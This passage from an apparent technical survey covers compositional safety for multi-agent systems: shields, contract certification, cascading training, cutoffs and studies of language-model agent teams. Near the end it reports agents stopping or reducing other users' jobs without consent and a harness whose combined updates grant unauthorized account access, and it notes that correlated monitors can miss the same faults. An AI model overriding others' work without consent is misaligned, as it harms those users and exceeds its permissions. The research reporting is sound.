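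Their counterexample meets the alignment requirement and fails on validity. Two agents act twice, and each one's reward depends only on the current state and its own action. But the first pair of actions also determines the state in which they act next, which depends on whether they chose the same action. In the best stored policy they choose differently. Agent 2's stored values show that it could do better by switching, provided that agent 1 acts as it does in that policy. Agent 1 does so, and agent 2 switches:

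| | Best stored policy | What the stored values promise | What the agents get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 134 | 134 | 93 |
| Agent 2 | 153 | 175 | 175 |
| Team | 287 | 309 | 268 |

Agent 2 gains 22 by switching, but the switch changes the next state, and agent 1 loses 41 as a result. The team loses overall even though the rewards split perfectly between the agents, because agent 1's value of 134 depended on agent 2 behaving as it did before the switch. Zhao and Li describe such a team as worse than every stored policy, but in this example it is worse than only the better of the two, since the other is worth 213.

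Merging groups in MA-Dec scaling carries the same risk, because each pair first trains without the other eight agents. But the merged group continues to train, so the agents can correct anything they learned that no longer holds. Recombining stored policies doesn't include this further training.

If no agent's actions affect another agent's movements or rewards, the stored values stay correct and each agent can choose freely. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to switch the whole team to one stored joint policy. Zhao and Li call this unconditionally safe, but it can't give different agents different goals unless a stored policy already does so. They also propose a learned selector that picks a stored policy for each agent based on the whole team's situation.

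They compared the three approaches on a 5 × 5 grid where two agents wanted the same area. When both headed for the same cell, one was blocked with a set probability, and blocking incurred a penalty. The table shows the team's total reward.

| Chance of a block | Each agent chooses | Team switches together | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.77 | 31.52 | 38.44 |
| 0.25 | 29.96 | 31.36 | 31.52 |
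| 0.5 | 21.04 | 31.27 | 30.94 |
| 0.75 | 13.67 | 31.15 | 30.71 |
| 1 | 7.07 | 31.24 | 31.18 |

Free choice worked best when the agents couldn't block each other, and did steadily worse as blocking became more likely. Larger teams made it worse still. When blocking was certain, the total fell to −6.52 for three agents and −37.00 for five, while teams that switched together stayed above 40. When the agents wanted different areas, free choice beat switching together by a wide margin.

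This isn't a clean test of the theory, because Zhao and Li deliberately left the collision penalty out of the stored values, and some of the decline comes from that omission rather than from changes in the teammates' behaviour. The omission can also make the supposedly unconditional rule fail, because switching together is safe only if the stored values include everything that matters. After they added a stored policy in which both agents head for the contested cell, the team switched to it and scored 7.08, although the library still contained policies worth 31.24.

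The selector has no such guarantee either. Zhao and Li argue that it should do at least as well as both fixed rules on every goal, but in three of the five rows it scored slightly below switching together. It did better than both rules in a simulation of 196 traffic signals in Manhattan. When all the signals had the same goal, 518 vehicles completed their trips with the selector, compared with 368 when each signal chose for itself and 356 when all switched together. With a different goal at each intersection, the figures were 483, 337 and 352. The traffic results don't include signals retrained from scratch for each goal, so they don't show how much performance the selector gives up by avoiding retraining.

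## Enforcing group requirements while the agents act

Agents that learn by trial and error will violate a safety requirement while they learn, and good results in training don't guarantee that they will satisfy it afterwards. A shield deals with both problems by removing unsafe actions before an agent can take them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that a shield depends on the requirement and a model of the environment, but not on how the agent learns. Engineers can therefore retrain or replace a policy and keep the same shield.

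### Computing a shield

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, describes the computation as a game between the agent and the environment. The algorithm starts from the unsafe states and works backwards. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does there, the environment can respond so that the next state is unsafe or already marked. When no more states qualify, the remaining ones form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if all its possible results lie in the winning region.

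Suppose a robot is driving towards the edge of a loading dock. Each second it can raise or lower its speed by 1 m/s or keep it the same, and it then moves for one second at the new speed. At 3 m/s and 2 metres from the edge, the robot is on the dock but already in a dangerous state. If it brakes, it reaches the edge at 2 m/s, and even if it brakes again, it goes 1 metre over. Stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 metres, so the winning region contains the states where the robot is at least that far from the edge.

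When the robot is moving at 3 m/s and is 9 metres from the edge, the shield prevents it from accelerating. Accelerating would leave the robot 5 metres from the edge at 4 m/s, and it needs 6 metres to stop from that speed. It would not fall until the fourth second, but once it had accelerated it could no longer avoid falling.

A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. It can also enforce a deadline, since a missed deadline can't be repaired later. A requirement that something happen eventually, with no deadline, is harder to enforce because the shield has no set moment when it must intervene.

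### One shield for the team, or one for each agent

The same algorithm works for a team if it treats the agents as one player choosing joint actions. This produces a central shield, and there is a best one, which permits every action that any safe shield permits. But its model grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents have to communicate to use it. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022) give the example of a requirement that an even number of agents choose a certain action, where no agent can tell whether its choice is safe until it knows what the others will do.

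If every agent has its own shield, the agents don't need to communicate, but every combination of individually permitted actions must be safe. Melcer and colleagues achieve this by computing a central shield and splitting it. For each state, their algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries to add actions for one agent at a time. It adds an action only if all the new combinations are safe and each agent can still keep track of its own shield's state. The resulting joint actions form a box inside the set of safe joint actions, like the boxes used to strengthen a requirement that doesn't split.

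In a grid world where two robots had five actions each, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the split shields permitted 22.07. The small average loss is a little misleading, because the split shields are more restrictive when the robots are close together, which is when they most need to coordinate. The method still has to compute the central shield, which for two robots had 71,130 states before duplicates and unreachable states were removed.

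Other researchers have assigned each shield to a region of space instead of a group of agents. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), an agent that crosses a border between regions needs permission from the shields on both sides. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents can get stuck at these borders because each shield lacks the other's information and so rejects safe moves. Its method merges the shields of nearby agents. But Brorholt and colleagues note that the merged shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee lasting safety. On the loading dock, a shield that checked three seconds ahead would let the robot accelerate at 9 metres.

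If groups overlap and each has its own shield, an agent in several groups has to obey all of their shields, which may leave it no permitted action. For example, a robot in a corridor may have to move right to avoid one neighbour and left to avoid another. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) studies such conflicts between collision-avoidance rules, which can also cause gridlock. Its method estimates where conflicts can arise and trains the agents to keep out of those areas. This makes conflicts rarer, but the training does not guarantee that the agents will always avoid them.

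### The platoon and the ordered rule

Brorholt and colleagues compute each agent's shield without a central shield. Each shield has to enforce the restricted projection of its agent's part of the team requirement, so that the part holds whatever the other agents do. If all these shields exist, the team is safe.

In the platoon, each car is responsible for the gap ahead of it. Most of these shields don't exist there, because a car cannot stop the car behind from hitting it, even if it can see the gap between them.

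The remedy is to compute the shields in order, starting from the back:

1. Compute a shield for the rearmost car, car 1, without assuming anything about the other cars' shields.
2. Remove from the model everything that car 1's requirement rules out, including hitting car 2. Compute car 2's shield in the model that remains.
3. Continue forwards. Each car may rely on the requirements of all the cars behind it, but not on those of the cars ahead.

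The proof relies on the fact that removing behaviour from a model cannot make a safe shield unsafe. Car 2's shield keeps the gap ahead safe in every run in which car 1 meets its requirement. Once car 1 has its shield, the platoon produces only such runs, so car 2's guarantee holds in the real platoon. The same argument then applies to car 3, and so on to the front.

In the theorem, the model for each car contains everything the cars behind could do under their most permissive central shield. Computing this exactly would require the computation the method is meant to avoid. But the proof works for any model that contains at least everything the shielded cars can do, so a model that excludes only collisions from behind is enough.

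The order also restricts what the model may leave out. A car that hits the one ahead stops, so the model for car 1, the rearmost car, must include the possibility that car 2 hits the car ahead and stops. Otherwise, cars 1 and 2 would rely on each other, and the ordered rule would no longer apply.

All the controlled cars have the same kind of requirement and observations, so one shield can work for all of them. The table lists the computation times.

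| Shield | Gaps must stay below | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Central, 3 cars | 200 m | Stopped after 12 hours, less than 3% done |
| Central, 3 cars | 50 m | 78 minutes |
| One per car, 3 cars | 50 m | 3 seconds |
| One per car, 10 cars | 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

These differences are about what one would expect from the number of states. Speeds range from −10 to 20 m/s in steps of 2 m/s, which gives 16 values. If gaps are in whole metres up to 200, a shield for one car must cover about 51,000 combinations of two speeds and a gap. A central shield must cover about 164 million combinations for three cars and about 6 × 10³² for ten.

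A second case study, a simulated chemical plant, shows that group requirements sometimes need strengthening before they can be guaranteed. Ten units pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. No unit may overflow, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, may not run empty. Unit 9 can't guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier can't cover the highest possible demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore also forbid units 1 to 8 from running empty, although the team requirement allows it. Units 1 to 3 can guarantee that they won't run empty without relying on other units, units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and so on down to units 9 and 10. Computing the shields took less than a second.

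### Training one agent at a time

A shield leaves each car free to choose among the safe actions, and the car still has to learn which ones keep the gap short. Brorholt and colleagues use *cascading* training, in which each agent trains only after all the agents it depends on have trained. One agent depends on another if the second agent's choices affect what the first observes.

A car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, so it depends on the car ahead. Without shields it would also depend on the car behind, which might hit it, and every pair of neighbours would form a cycle. The shields remove these cycles by preventing the collisions, so training can start with the car behind the uncontrolled leader and continue backwards. This is the reverse of the order in which the cars rely on one another for safety. The order is also reversed in the chemical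 plant, where training starts with units 9 and 10.

In the experiments on ten cars, the cost was the sum of the nine gaps over 100 seconds. The last column converts this into an average gap, assuming one measurement per second.

| Method | Cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded cars acting at random | 71,871 | 80 m |
| Shielded cars with cascading training | 26,435 | 29 m |
| Best result of MAPPO, without shields | 16,854 | At most 19 m |

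A single shielded learner that chose actions for all nine cars did only slightly better than random. MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for training several agents, had to learn safety from a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step. Its best policy kept the cars very close together, at the risk of a crash, and many of its other policies had costs over 100,000, mostly because of penalties. In the chemical plant, cascading training reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for the best result of the single shielded learner and 291 for that of MAPPO. These figures don't isolate the effect of training in order, because MAPPO is a different kind of learning algorithm and ran with default settings in the platoon experiment.

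Cascading training doesn't work if the agents' dependencies form a cycle. It also teaches each agent to minimize only its own cost. Suppose the front controlled car could lower its cost by 1 unit by braking late, but this would raise the cost of each of the eight cars behind it by 1 unit. It would learn to brake late, although the platoon's total cost would rise by 7 units.

Assuming that each agent finds its own best policy and that there is only one such policy, Brorholt and colleagues prove that the policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can do better without making another worse off. The policies in the example are Pareto optimal because any change that helps the eight cars would make the front car worse off. But if braking early and braking late were equally good for the front car, it might learn to brake late, making the others worse off without benefiting any car.

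### Certifying circular promises

Some teams have no suitable order because each agent needs a promise from the others. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, handles this case by checking all the promises together.

Their introductory example has the same structure as the one-lane bridge, with rewards added. The team earns the most when robot 1 enters and robot 2 stays off. If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always stay off, and the team never earns the highest reward. If robot 2 guarantees that it will always stay off, robot 1's shield can allow robot 1 to enter.

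The example shows the weakness of treating teammates as opponents, but not every set of individual shields has this weakness. Starting from "both stay off", the algorithm of Melcer and colleagues would also let one of the robots enter. But it might pick robot 2, because it goes through actions in an arbitrary order that doesn't depend on rewards.

A contract here is a list of promises, one per agent, and every promise must be a safety property. Adalat and colleagues certify a contract if it meets two conditions:

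1. The promises together imply the team requirement.
2. The starting state lies in a winning region where the agents can keep all the promises by choosing their actions independently.

The first condition is soundness, and the second makes sure that the promises are realisable from the start, which rules out contradictory ones.

To find the winning region, the method combines the environment's model with one monitor per promise, which records whether that promise can still hold. It then removes states in stages:

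1. Remove every state in which some promise is already broken.
2. Remove every state that has no suitable box of actions. A suitable box gives each agent at least one action, and every combination of these actions leads only to states that remain.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The process must end because the model is finite. The result is a *fixed point*, meaning that another round would change nothing. Each remaining state has a suitable box, and each agent's shield permits that agent's side of it.

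Circular promises are sound here because the team starts in the winning region, and any combination of permitted actions keeps it there for one more step. By induction the team never leaves, so nobody breaks a promise. The two aisles that could both jam under ordinary contracts can't jam here, because any joint action that jams either one leads to a state that the method has removed.

Each agent has its own shield, but the shields are computed together from the whole environment and every agent's monitor, so the computation can grow exponentially with the size of the team, as it can for a central shield. The platoon in the experiments had only two controlled cars, with speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps below 20. Brorholt and colleagues handled nine controlled cars and much larger ranges because they did not have to build a joint model. The ordered rule is therefore the better choice when an order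 exists, and joint certification is for small teams whose agents rely on one another.

### Choosing among certified contracts

A requirement may have several certified contracts. On the bridge, "robot 1 always stays off" and "robot 2 always stays off" are equally safe, and which is better depends on the rewards. Adalat and colleagues certify a library of contracts before training, and a learning rule then chooses among them as the agents train.

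The rule first tries each contract for a block of five or ten episodes. After that, it picks the contract with the highest sum of average team reward and a bonus, which is larger for contracts it has tried less. Recent blocks count for more, because a contract that did badly at first may do well once the agents have learned to use it. The paper doesn't prove that the rule settles on the best contract.

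Switching between contracts is safe if all the agents switch together and only between episodes. In the bridge example, suppose the current contract requires robot 2 to stay off the bridge. Robot 1 may then be on the bridge mid-episode, and switching at that moment to "robot 1 always stays off" would break the new contract immediately. If only robot 2 switched, neither robot would have to stay off. The agents therefore have to communicate occasionally during training to agree on a contract, but they don't need to communicate during an episode.

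Another theorem is that the best result available from the library equals the best safe result overall if some contract in the library permits an optimal policy. This is true almost by definition, so what matters is whether the library contains such a contract. The paper describes one that always meets this condition because it permits only the optimal joint action in every state the team can reach, but writing it requires already knowing the optimal policy.

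The search considers only short formulas. Apart from the team requirement itself, a promise can be little more than "always p", where p comes from a prepared list of statements. Someone has to write that list, and a statement such as "holder 1 has not abandoned its plate" already contains most of the idea behind the promise. So the search automates part of what Brorholt and colleagues do by hand, but people still have to work out what the agents might usefully promise one another.

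### Results in six environments

The experiments compared 15 learning methods in six environments, each with two or three learning agents. Every method had three runs of a million steps. In the table, "individual shields" are shields that require each agent to guarantee the whole team requirement, whatever its teammates do.

| Environment | Team requirement | Individual shields exist? | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
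|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every gap stays safe | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | No train gets deadlocked | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent fails in an attempt to load food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back until it reaches the goal | No | 2 | 1 |
| RWARE | Unloaded robots don't keep blocking those with requested shelves | No | 1,369 | 16 |

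In the three environments where individual shields exist, agents with contract shields received higher rewards than agents with individual shields. With contract shields, rewards came close to those of a shielded learner that controls the whole team, which are roughly the best possible.

The benefit of the promises is clearest in Pressure Plate, where two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. Without promises, the runner can't safely pass a door, because a holder might step off its plate and cut off the way back. In the certified contract, each holder promises to stay on its plate until the runner reaches the goal, and the runner takes responsibility for the team requirement. Adalat and colleagues compared this contract with a conservative shield that never let the runner enter a doorway, so the comparison is weak evidence of how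 good the contract is.

In Connector, an agent can't guarantee that its reserved route stays clear, because it can't force a teammate off it. The teammate could promise to keep away, though, and a contract can include that promise. In RWARE, whether a robot gets out of the way can depend on both robots' moves in the same step, so no single action is safe against everything the other robot might do.

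The "No" entries apply only to individual shields built on the assumption that the other agents are opponents. Certified contracts drop that assumption and produce a separate shield for each agent in all three environments. The algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, which splits a central shield, doesn't make the assumption either, but it isn't among the 15 methods, so the experiments don't show how much promises improve on that algorithm.

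They also hardly test the rule for choosing contracts. In Pressure Plate, only one contract passed certification, so there was nothing to choose. In the other environments, at most two certified contracts were stricter than the team requirement, according to the paper. The rest are presumably rewordings of the team requirement, which would leave very few real alternatives to choose from.

Training with contracts took about as long as training with individual shields (0.73 and 0.77 hours for one algorithm in Car Platoon). These figures exclude the time to build the library, which would grow fastest with the size of the team.

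### What each agent can work out for itself

Without communication, an agent can use a shield only if it can work out which actions are currently permitted from the contract in force and what it has observed so far. Adalat and colleagues call this *mask identifiability*. It isn't one of the two certification conditions, so an engineer has to check it separately. A contract that passes certification can still be unusable without communication.

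*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example in which the team's safety depends on which agent adapts to the other. Two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. The team is safe if agent 2 always chooses the same action and agent 1 adapts to it. If agent 1 always chooses the same action instead, agent 2 would have to adapt, which it can't do without knowing the state.

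In a larger environment, a choice like this in one state can rule out choices in others, so Melcer and colleagues use a solver for logical constraints to make all the choices together. Finding shields for agents with different observations is undecidable in general, so the method must sometimes fail even when suitable shields exist. But in a grid world where agents see only the neighbouring squares unless they switch on a flashlight, it succeeded where simpler methods failed.

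Remembering earlier observations can help a lot. An agent that has just seen where its teammate is knows which moves are safe for a short time after the light goes out. In the larger flashlight world, with the shorter of two recharging times, the average return rose from −52.4 to 57.2 when the shields accounted for one previous step.

Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, build shields with a longer memory. Each agent's shield tracks every situation consistent with what the agent has seen and permits only actions that are safe in all of them. Even agents that see nothing can avoid each other this way if their shields follow a common timetable.

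Their tests, with three agents moving at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, clearly show the drawbacks of limited sight. "Radius" is how far each agent can see.

| Shield | Radius | Runs with a collision | Runs where the shield had no safe action to offer | Runs where all reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Cautious | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
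| Cautious | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

The cautious shield avoids collisions mostly by keeping the agents where they are. The permissive one lets them move, but with a radius of 1 it runs out of safe actions in two runs out of five. Those runs have no collisions, but a real robot would still have to do something when its shield permits no action. A certified contract prevents this if the agents can identify their permitted actions, because every state in its winning region has at least one such action for each agent.

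### When the model is wrong

All these guarantees apply to the real system only if the model is accurate. If the loading dock floor is slippery and the robot's brakes fail for one second, a robot moving at 3 m/s and 3 metres from the edge will go over it, even though its shield classifies that state as safe. For contract shields, the finite model must include every transition that could affect a promise and correctly specify which statements are true in each state.

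Good models are hard to write even for small artificial worlds. Melcer and colleagues report that they went through several versions for their 2022 experiments, each with "subtle but serious bugs". Splitting a shield doesn't reduce this risk, because the individual shields are built from the same model and contain the same errors. Sharing a shield among several agents can make an error more harmful. If the platoon's model overestimates how hard a car can brake, all nine controlled cars will follow too closely at once.

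Where failures are possible but rare, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends probabilistic shields, which permit an action if the agent can still keep the risk of an accident within a limit over a given number of steps. These shields require reliable probabilities, and the limit applies to each decision separately rather than to the whole run. Suppose the limit is 10% over four steps, and a risky shortcut has an 8% chance of causing an accident each time. The shield permits the shortcut at every step because the agent could act safely afterwards. An agent that takes it all four times has a 28% chance of an accident. Anyone who needs a limit for the whole run therefore has to calculate or measure the risk of the shielded policy.

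## Combining evidence from groups that were verified separately

A proof, a shield or a set of test runs usually covers one group, but a safety argument has to cover the whole team. If the split is sound, the team's failure probability is at most the sum of the groups' failure probabilities, because the lower bound for agents that divide a task with ordered steps also applies to groups.

### Adding up the failure probabilities

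The table applies this bound to parts that each hold with probability 0.99. Its pairs, triples and groups of four are those of a ten-agent team.

| Parts | Sum of failure probabilities | All parts hold with probability at least | Probability if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 groups | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.951 |
| 9 groups of four | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.914 |
| 45 pairs | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.636 |
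| 120 triples | 1.20 | 0 | 0.299 |

The bound is useful only when there are few groups. With 120 triples it guarantees nothing, because different triples could fail in different runs, leaving at least one failure in every run. A guarantee of 0.95 for the team requires each of the 45 pairs to fail in at most one run in 900, or each of the 120 triples to fail in at most one run in 2,400.

Checking pairs exhaustively takes the least computing, but the nine groups of four, which together include every pair, give a better guarantee here. The comparison is a little unfair because a group of four contains six pairs and so has more ways to fail.

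Proofs avoid the problem because if an engineer has proved that each pair always keeps its distance, every failure probability is zero and so is the sum. Checking many small groups therefore works much better with proofs than with tests. However, the proofs may all depend on one model of the environment. If that model has a 1% chance of being wrong, the reviewer should subtract 1% once for the whole set, not once for each of the 45 pairs.

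### Failures that coincide and failures that don't

The figures in the last column of the table are higher, but they are not guaranteed. For the 45 pairs, the true probability could be anywhere from 0.55, if no two pairs ever fail in the same run, to 0.99, if they always fail together.

Pairs that share a robot will often fail together, since one robot with a faulty sensor can make nine pairs fail at once. Assuming independence then underestimates the team's chance of success. It overestimates that chance when groups compete for something scarce, like the two robots with one working charger.

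Redundancy reverses the effect. A team that needs at least one robot on watch fails only if all its watchers fail, so coinciding failures are the worst case. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, give an example with two beliefs, each wrong 20% of the time:

| What causes a loss | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Either belief is wrong | 36% | 20% |
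| Both beliefs are wrong | 4% | 20% |

They also measured how often copies of one language model make the same mistake about a teammate. A copy of Claude Opus 5.5 misread a teammate 11% of the time, and three copies observing the same teammate all misread it 9% of the time. If their errors were independent, that would happen 0.15% of the time. So when one copy was wrong, the other two were also wrong about four times in five. For the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 32% and 16%, so the other two were also wrong about half the time. Claude Opus 5.5 made far fewer mistakes, but a third observer added little protection against the ones it did make.

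Using different models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong. This agreement is substantially higher for accurate models and for models with the same developer or base architecture.

Without evidence about how often the members of a redundant team fail together, we can only assume that the team succeeds as often as its most reliable member. For example, two monitors that each catch 95% of faults might both miss the same 5%.

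### Why the figures must come from the full team

As with agents that train separately, each probability in the sum must describe how a group performs while the whole team is running. Results for a group alone may not hold once the other groups are present, as with the stored values that Zhao and Li studied. They also can't reveal the kind of forbidden capability described in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, which agents reach only together.

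The figures must also refer to the same mix of conditions. Suppose group 1 succeeds in 99% of day shifts and group 2 in 99% of night shifts. If each group always fails in the other's shift, the team fails in every shift, even though the two failure probabilities add up to only 2%.

Recording every group during runs of the full team can provide suitable figures. But if those runs are available, testing the team requirement directly usually takes fewer of them. Showing with 95% confidence that one pair fails at most once in 900 runs takes about 2,700 runs without a failure. Showing this for all 45 pairs, with 95% confidence that all 45 conclusions are correct, takes about 6,100. Showing directly, with the same confidence, that the team succeeds at least 95% of the time takes 59 runs without a failure. The records for each group are still useful for locating faults.

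Adding up group failures makes more sense when the figures come from a worst-case analysis, which covers anything the other groups might do within their contracts. Adding them up is also useful when nobody can observe the whole requirement at once, for example because the groups work at different sites.

### Cutoffs

Results for a small team sometimes extend to larger ones. A *cutoff* for a property is a team size c such that the property holds for a team of c agents exactly when it holds for each larger team. An engineer can then check one team of size c to learn whether the property holds for every larger team, but must check smaller teams separately.

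The best-known cutoffs are for token rings. Identical processes stand in a ring and pass a single token in one direction, and holding the token can serve as permission to do something, such as enter the one-lane bridge. Khalimov (2018), in *Reactive Synthesis*, lists the cutoffs that Emerson and Namjoshi proved:

| What the property concerns | Processes mentioned | Gaps that may contain other processes | Cutoff |
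|---|---|---|---|
| Every process | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Every process and the next one | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Every two processes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Every process, the next one and any other | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In each row, the cutoff is the number of processes mentioned plus the number of gaps. *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) explains the idea behind the proofs. It matters whether the token goes directly from one mentioned process to another or passes through others on the way, but not how many others it passes through, so one process can stand in for all those in a gap.

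The requirement "no two robots are on the bridge together" is 2-coherent, so checking every pair of robots in a given run of the full team is enough to verify it for that run. Its cutoff in a token ring is still 4. The other robots can affect how a pair behaves, so a ring of two robots may not show everything that a pair could do in a ring of twenty.

Different parts of a requirement can have different cutoffs. Khalimov's example is an arbiter, a program that grants access to a shared resource. Checking that no two processes have access at once requires a ring of four processes, but a ring of two is enough to check that every request is eventually granted. Khalimov proves that one can check each part at its own cutoff, and that the combined result holds for all rings at least as large as the larger cutoff.

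These theorems require that the token carry no message and that every process that receives it eventually pass it on. The property must put all its "for every process" and "for some process" phrases first, followed by a condition on the whole run. "If every user behaves, then every process responds" doesn't have this form. Khalimov replaces such contracts with a stricter requirement on each process, which assumes only that that process's own user behaves and that the token keeps coming back.

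### Counting the agents that a property mentions

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) defines a class of systems whose cutoff is even easier to find. All the agents in such a system are copies of one finite-state template, and every action involves either one agent or all of them. For a property of the form "for every k different agents, …", the cutoff is k.

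The proof compares a team of k agents with a larger team. Deleting the extra agents from any run of the larger team leaves a possible run of the smaller one. Conversely, the extra agents can copy agent 1, so the k agents can still behave as they would alone. All the agents are identical, so it doesn't matter which k agents one checks.

In one example, each robot moves along its own track, and its position sensor may be wrong by one place. A robot halts when its sensor shows 3 or more, and the goal region covers places 2 to 4. One property is that a robot that has halted knows every other robot is in the goal region. This property refers to two robots, so the tool built a system of two and verified it in under 0.1 seconds. Ordinary model checking of 90 robots didn't finish within an hour, and even a result for 90 would not have shown that the property holds for 91.

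The restrictions exclude much of what makes teams difficult. The model can't represent a handover between two robots, because a handover involves more than one agent but not all of them. Properties also can't refer to the "next" step, because such properties can be used to count the agents, which makes the verification problem undecidable.

### When small teams are not enough

No algorithm can decide, for every finite-state program and every property, whether the property holds at all team sizes. The problem is undecidable even for safety properties in a one-way ring if the token can carry one of two values. Aminof and colleagues prove that it is also undecidable for general networks if processes can choose where to send the token.

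Some properties have no cutoff. For example, "the robots can leave in pairs with nobody left over" holds only for teams with an even number of robots. Horn and Sangnier (2020), in *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks*, study when an algorithm can determine whether a cutoff exists. In their networks, processes communicate in pairs, and the property is that all of them can reach their final states. The problem is decidable, but if one process acts as a leader, the running time can exceed a tower of exponentials of any fixed height.

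A cutoff can also be much larger than anyone would guess. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, construct a small program with a state that no team of fewer than 16 processes can reach:

1. The first move sends one process into a cycle of three states and all the others into a cycle of five.
2. Each further move advances every process by one state but removes one process from the five-state cycle.
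3. The final move needs a process at the end of each cycle at the same time, which first happens after 14 of these moves.

That makes 16 moves, and each needs a different process to start it. If the final state represented an accident, someone could verify every team size from 2 to 15 without finding it. With cycles of 7 and 11 states, the accident would need 78 processes.

Practical programs can have much smaller cutoffs. Jaber and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this, which roughly ensure that a process can reach the state of interest without needing other processes to be in particular states. Seven applications, including a landing protocol for small airports, met these conditions and had cutoffs from 2 to 5. Verifying each application at its cutoff took at most 17.1 seconds, but with more than nine processes, verification exceeded a 30-minute limit for every application.

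None of these theorems covers language-model agents, which don't follow a known finite program. Evidence about teams of such agents has to come from experiments.

### Agents that serve different users

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each work for a different user but draw on a shared resource. They chose requests that current models could handle individually, so that poor results would reflect a lack of coordination. In one arrangement, a single coordinator served all the users. In the others, each user had a separate agent, with or without a way to send messages. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios across four environments, normally with 20 runs of each scenario in each arrangement.

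The table gives results for three environments. "Separate" means separate agents that could exchange messages.

| Environment | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
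| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, agents arranged a group order or booking in which one user had a special request. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as separate agents did.

With the computing budget, the groups couldn't all meet their own requirements. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens and the budget was 100 million. The agents couldn't all meet the requirement to finish their users' jobs, so they had to decide what to drop. Paliskara and colleagues say the results are consistent with no agent taking responsibility for that decision. Adding a team lead with no jobs of its own, and telling it to rank the jobs by value, raised the score above the coordinator's for teams of four and eight.

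The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four users to 10% in teams of sixteen. The scenarios also changed with team size, so size may not explain the whole drop, but a good result with four agents would have been weak evidence of how sixteen would behave.

Agents in the clinic did not always have all the facts about a patient, and did not always act on them when they did. When the facts arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all of them for 80% of the patients the agents missed. The agents could often have succeeded, and the same model did better as a coordinator, so evidence from one arrangement did not carry over to the other. For Sonnet 5, a single agent had all the facts in only 47% of such cases, so many failures may have happened because no agent saw enough to meet its requirement. Stricter instructions to book patients the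 same day and act on information from other callers raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, in both cases higher than with the same model as coordinator.

With group orders, the agent again often acted without information it needed. The special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of runs that ended in an order, but the agent had read it before ordering in only 47–67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, agents fulfilled the request in 73.1% of the Opus 5 reruns, compared with 45.5% without it. Having a lead place the order raised the rate only to 47.4%, so a remedy that works in one environment may do little in another.

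A team can also score well while violating users' individual requirements. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The scores came from the environments' logs, but a language model judged whether the users' agents had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

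### Safe updates that are unsafe together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, studied a single agent instead of a team, treating the components of its harness as the parts. The harness is the software that determines what a language model remembers, which instructions it follows and which tools it can use. Some harnesses update these components automatically from experience. In an illustrative case, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account that the group may access. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the account.

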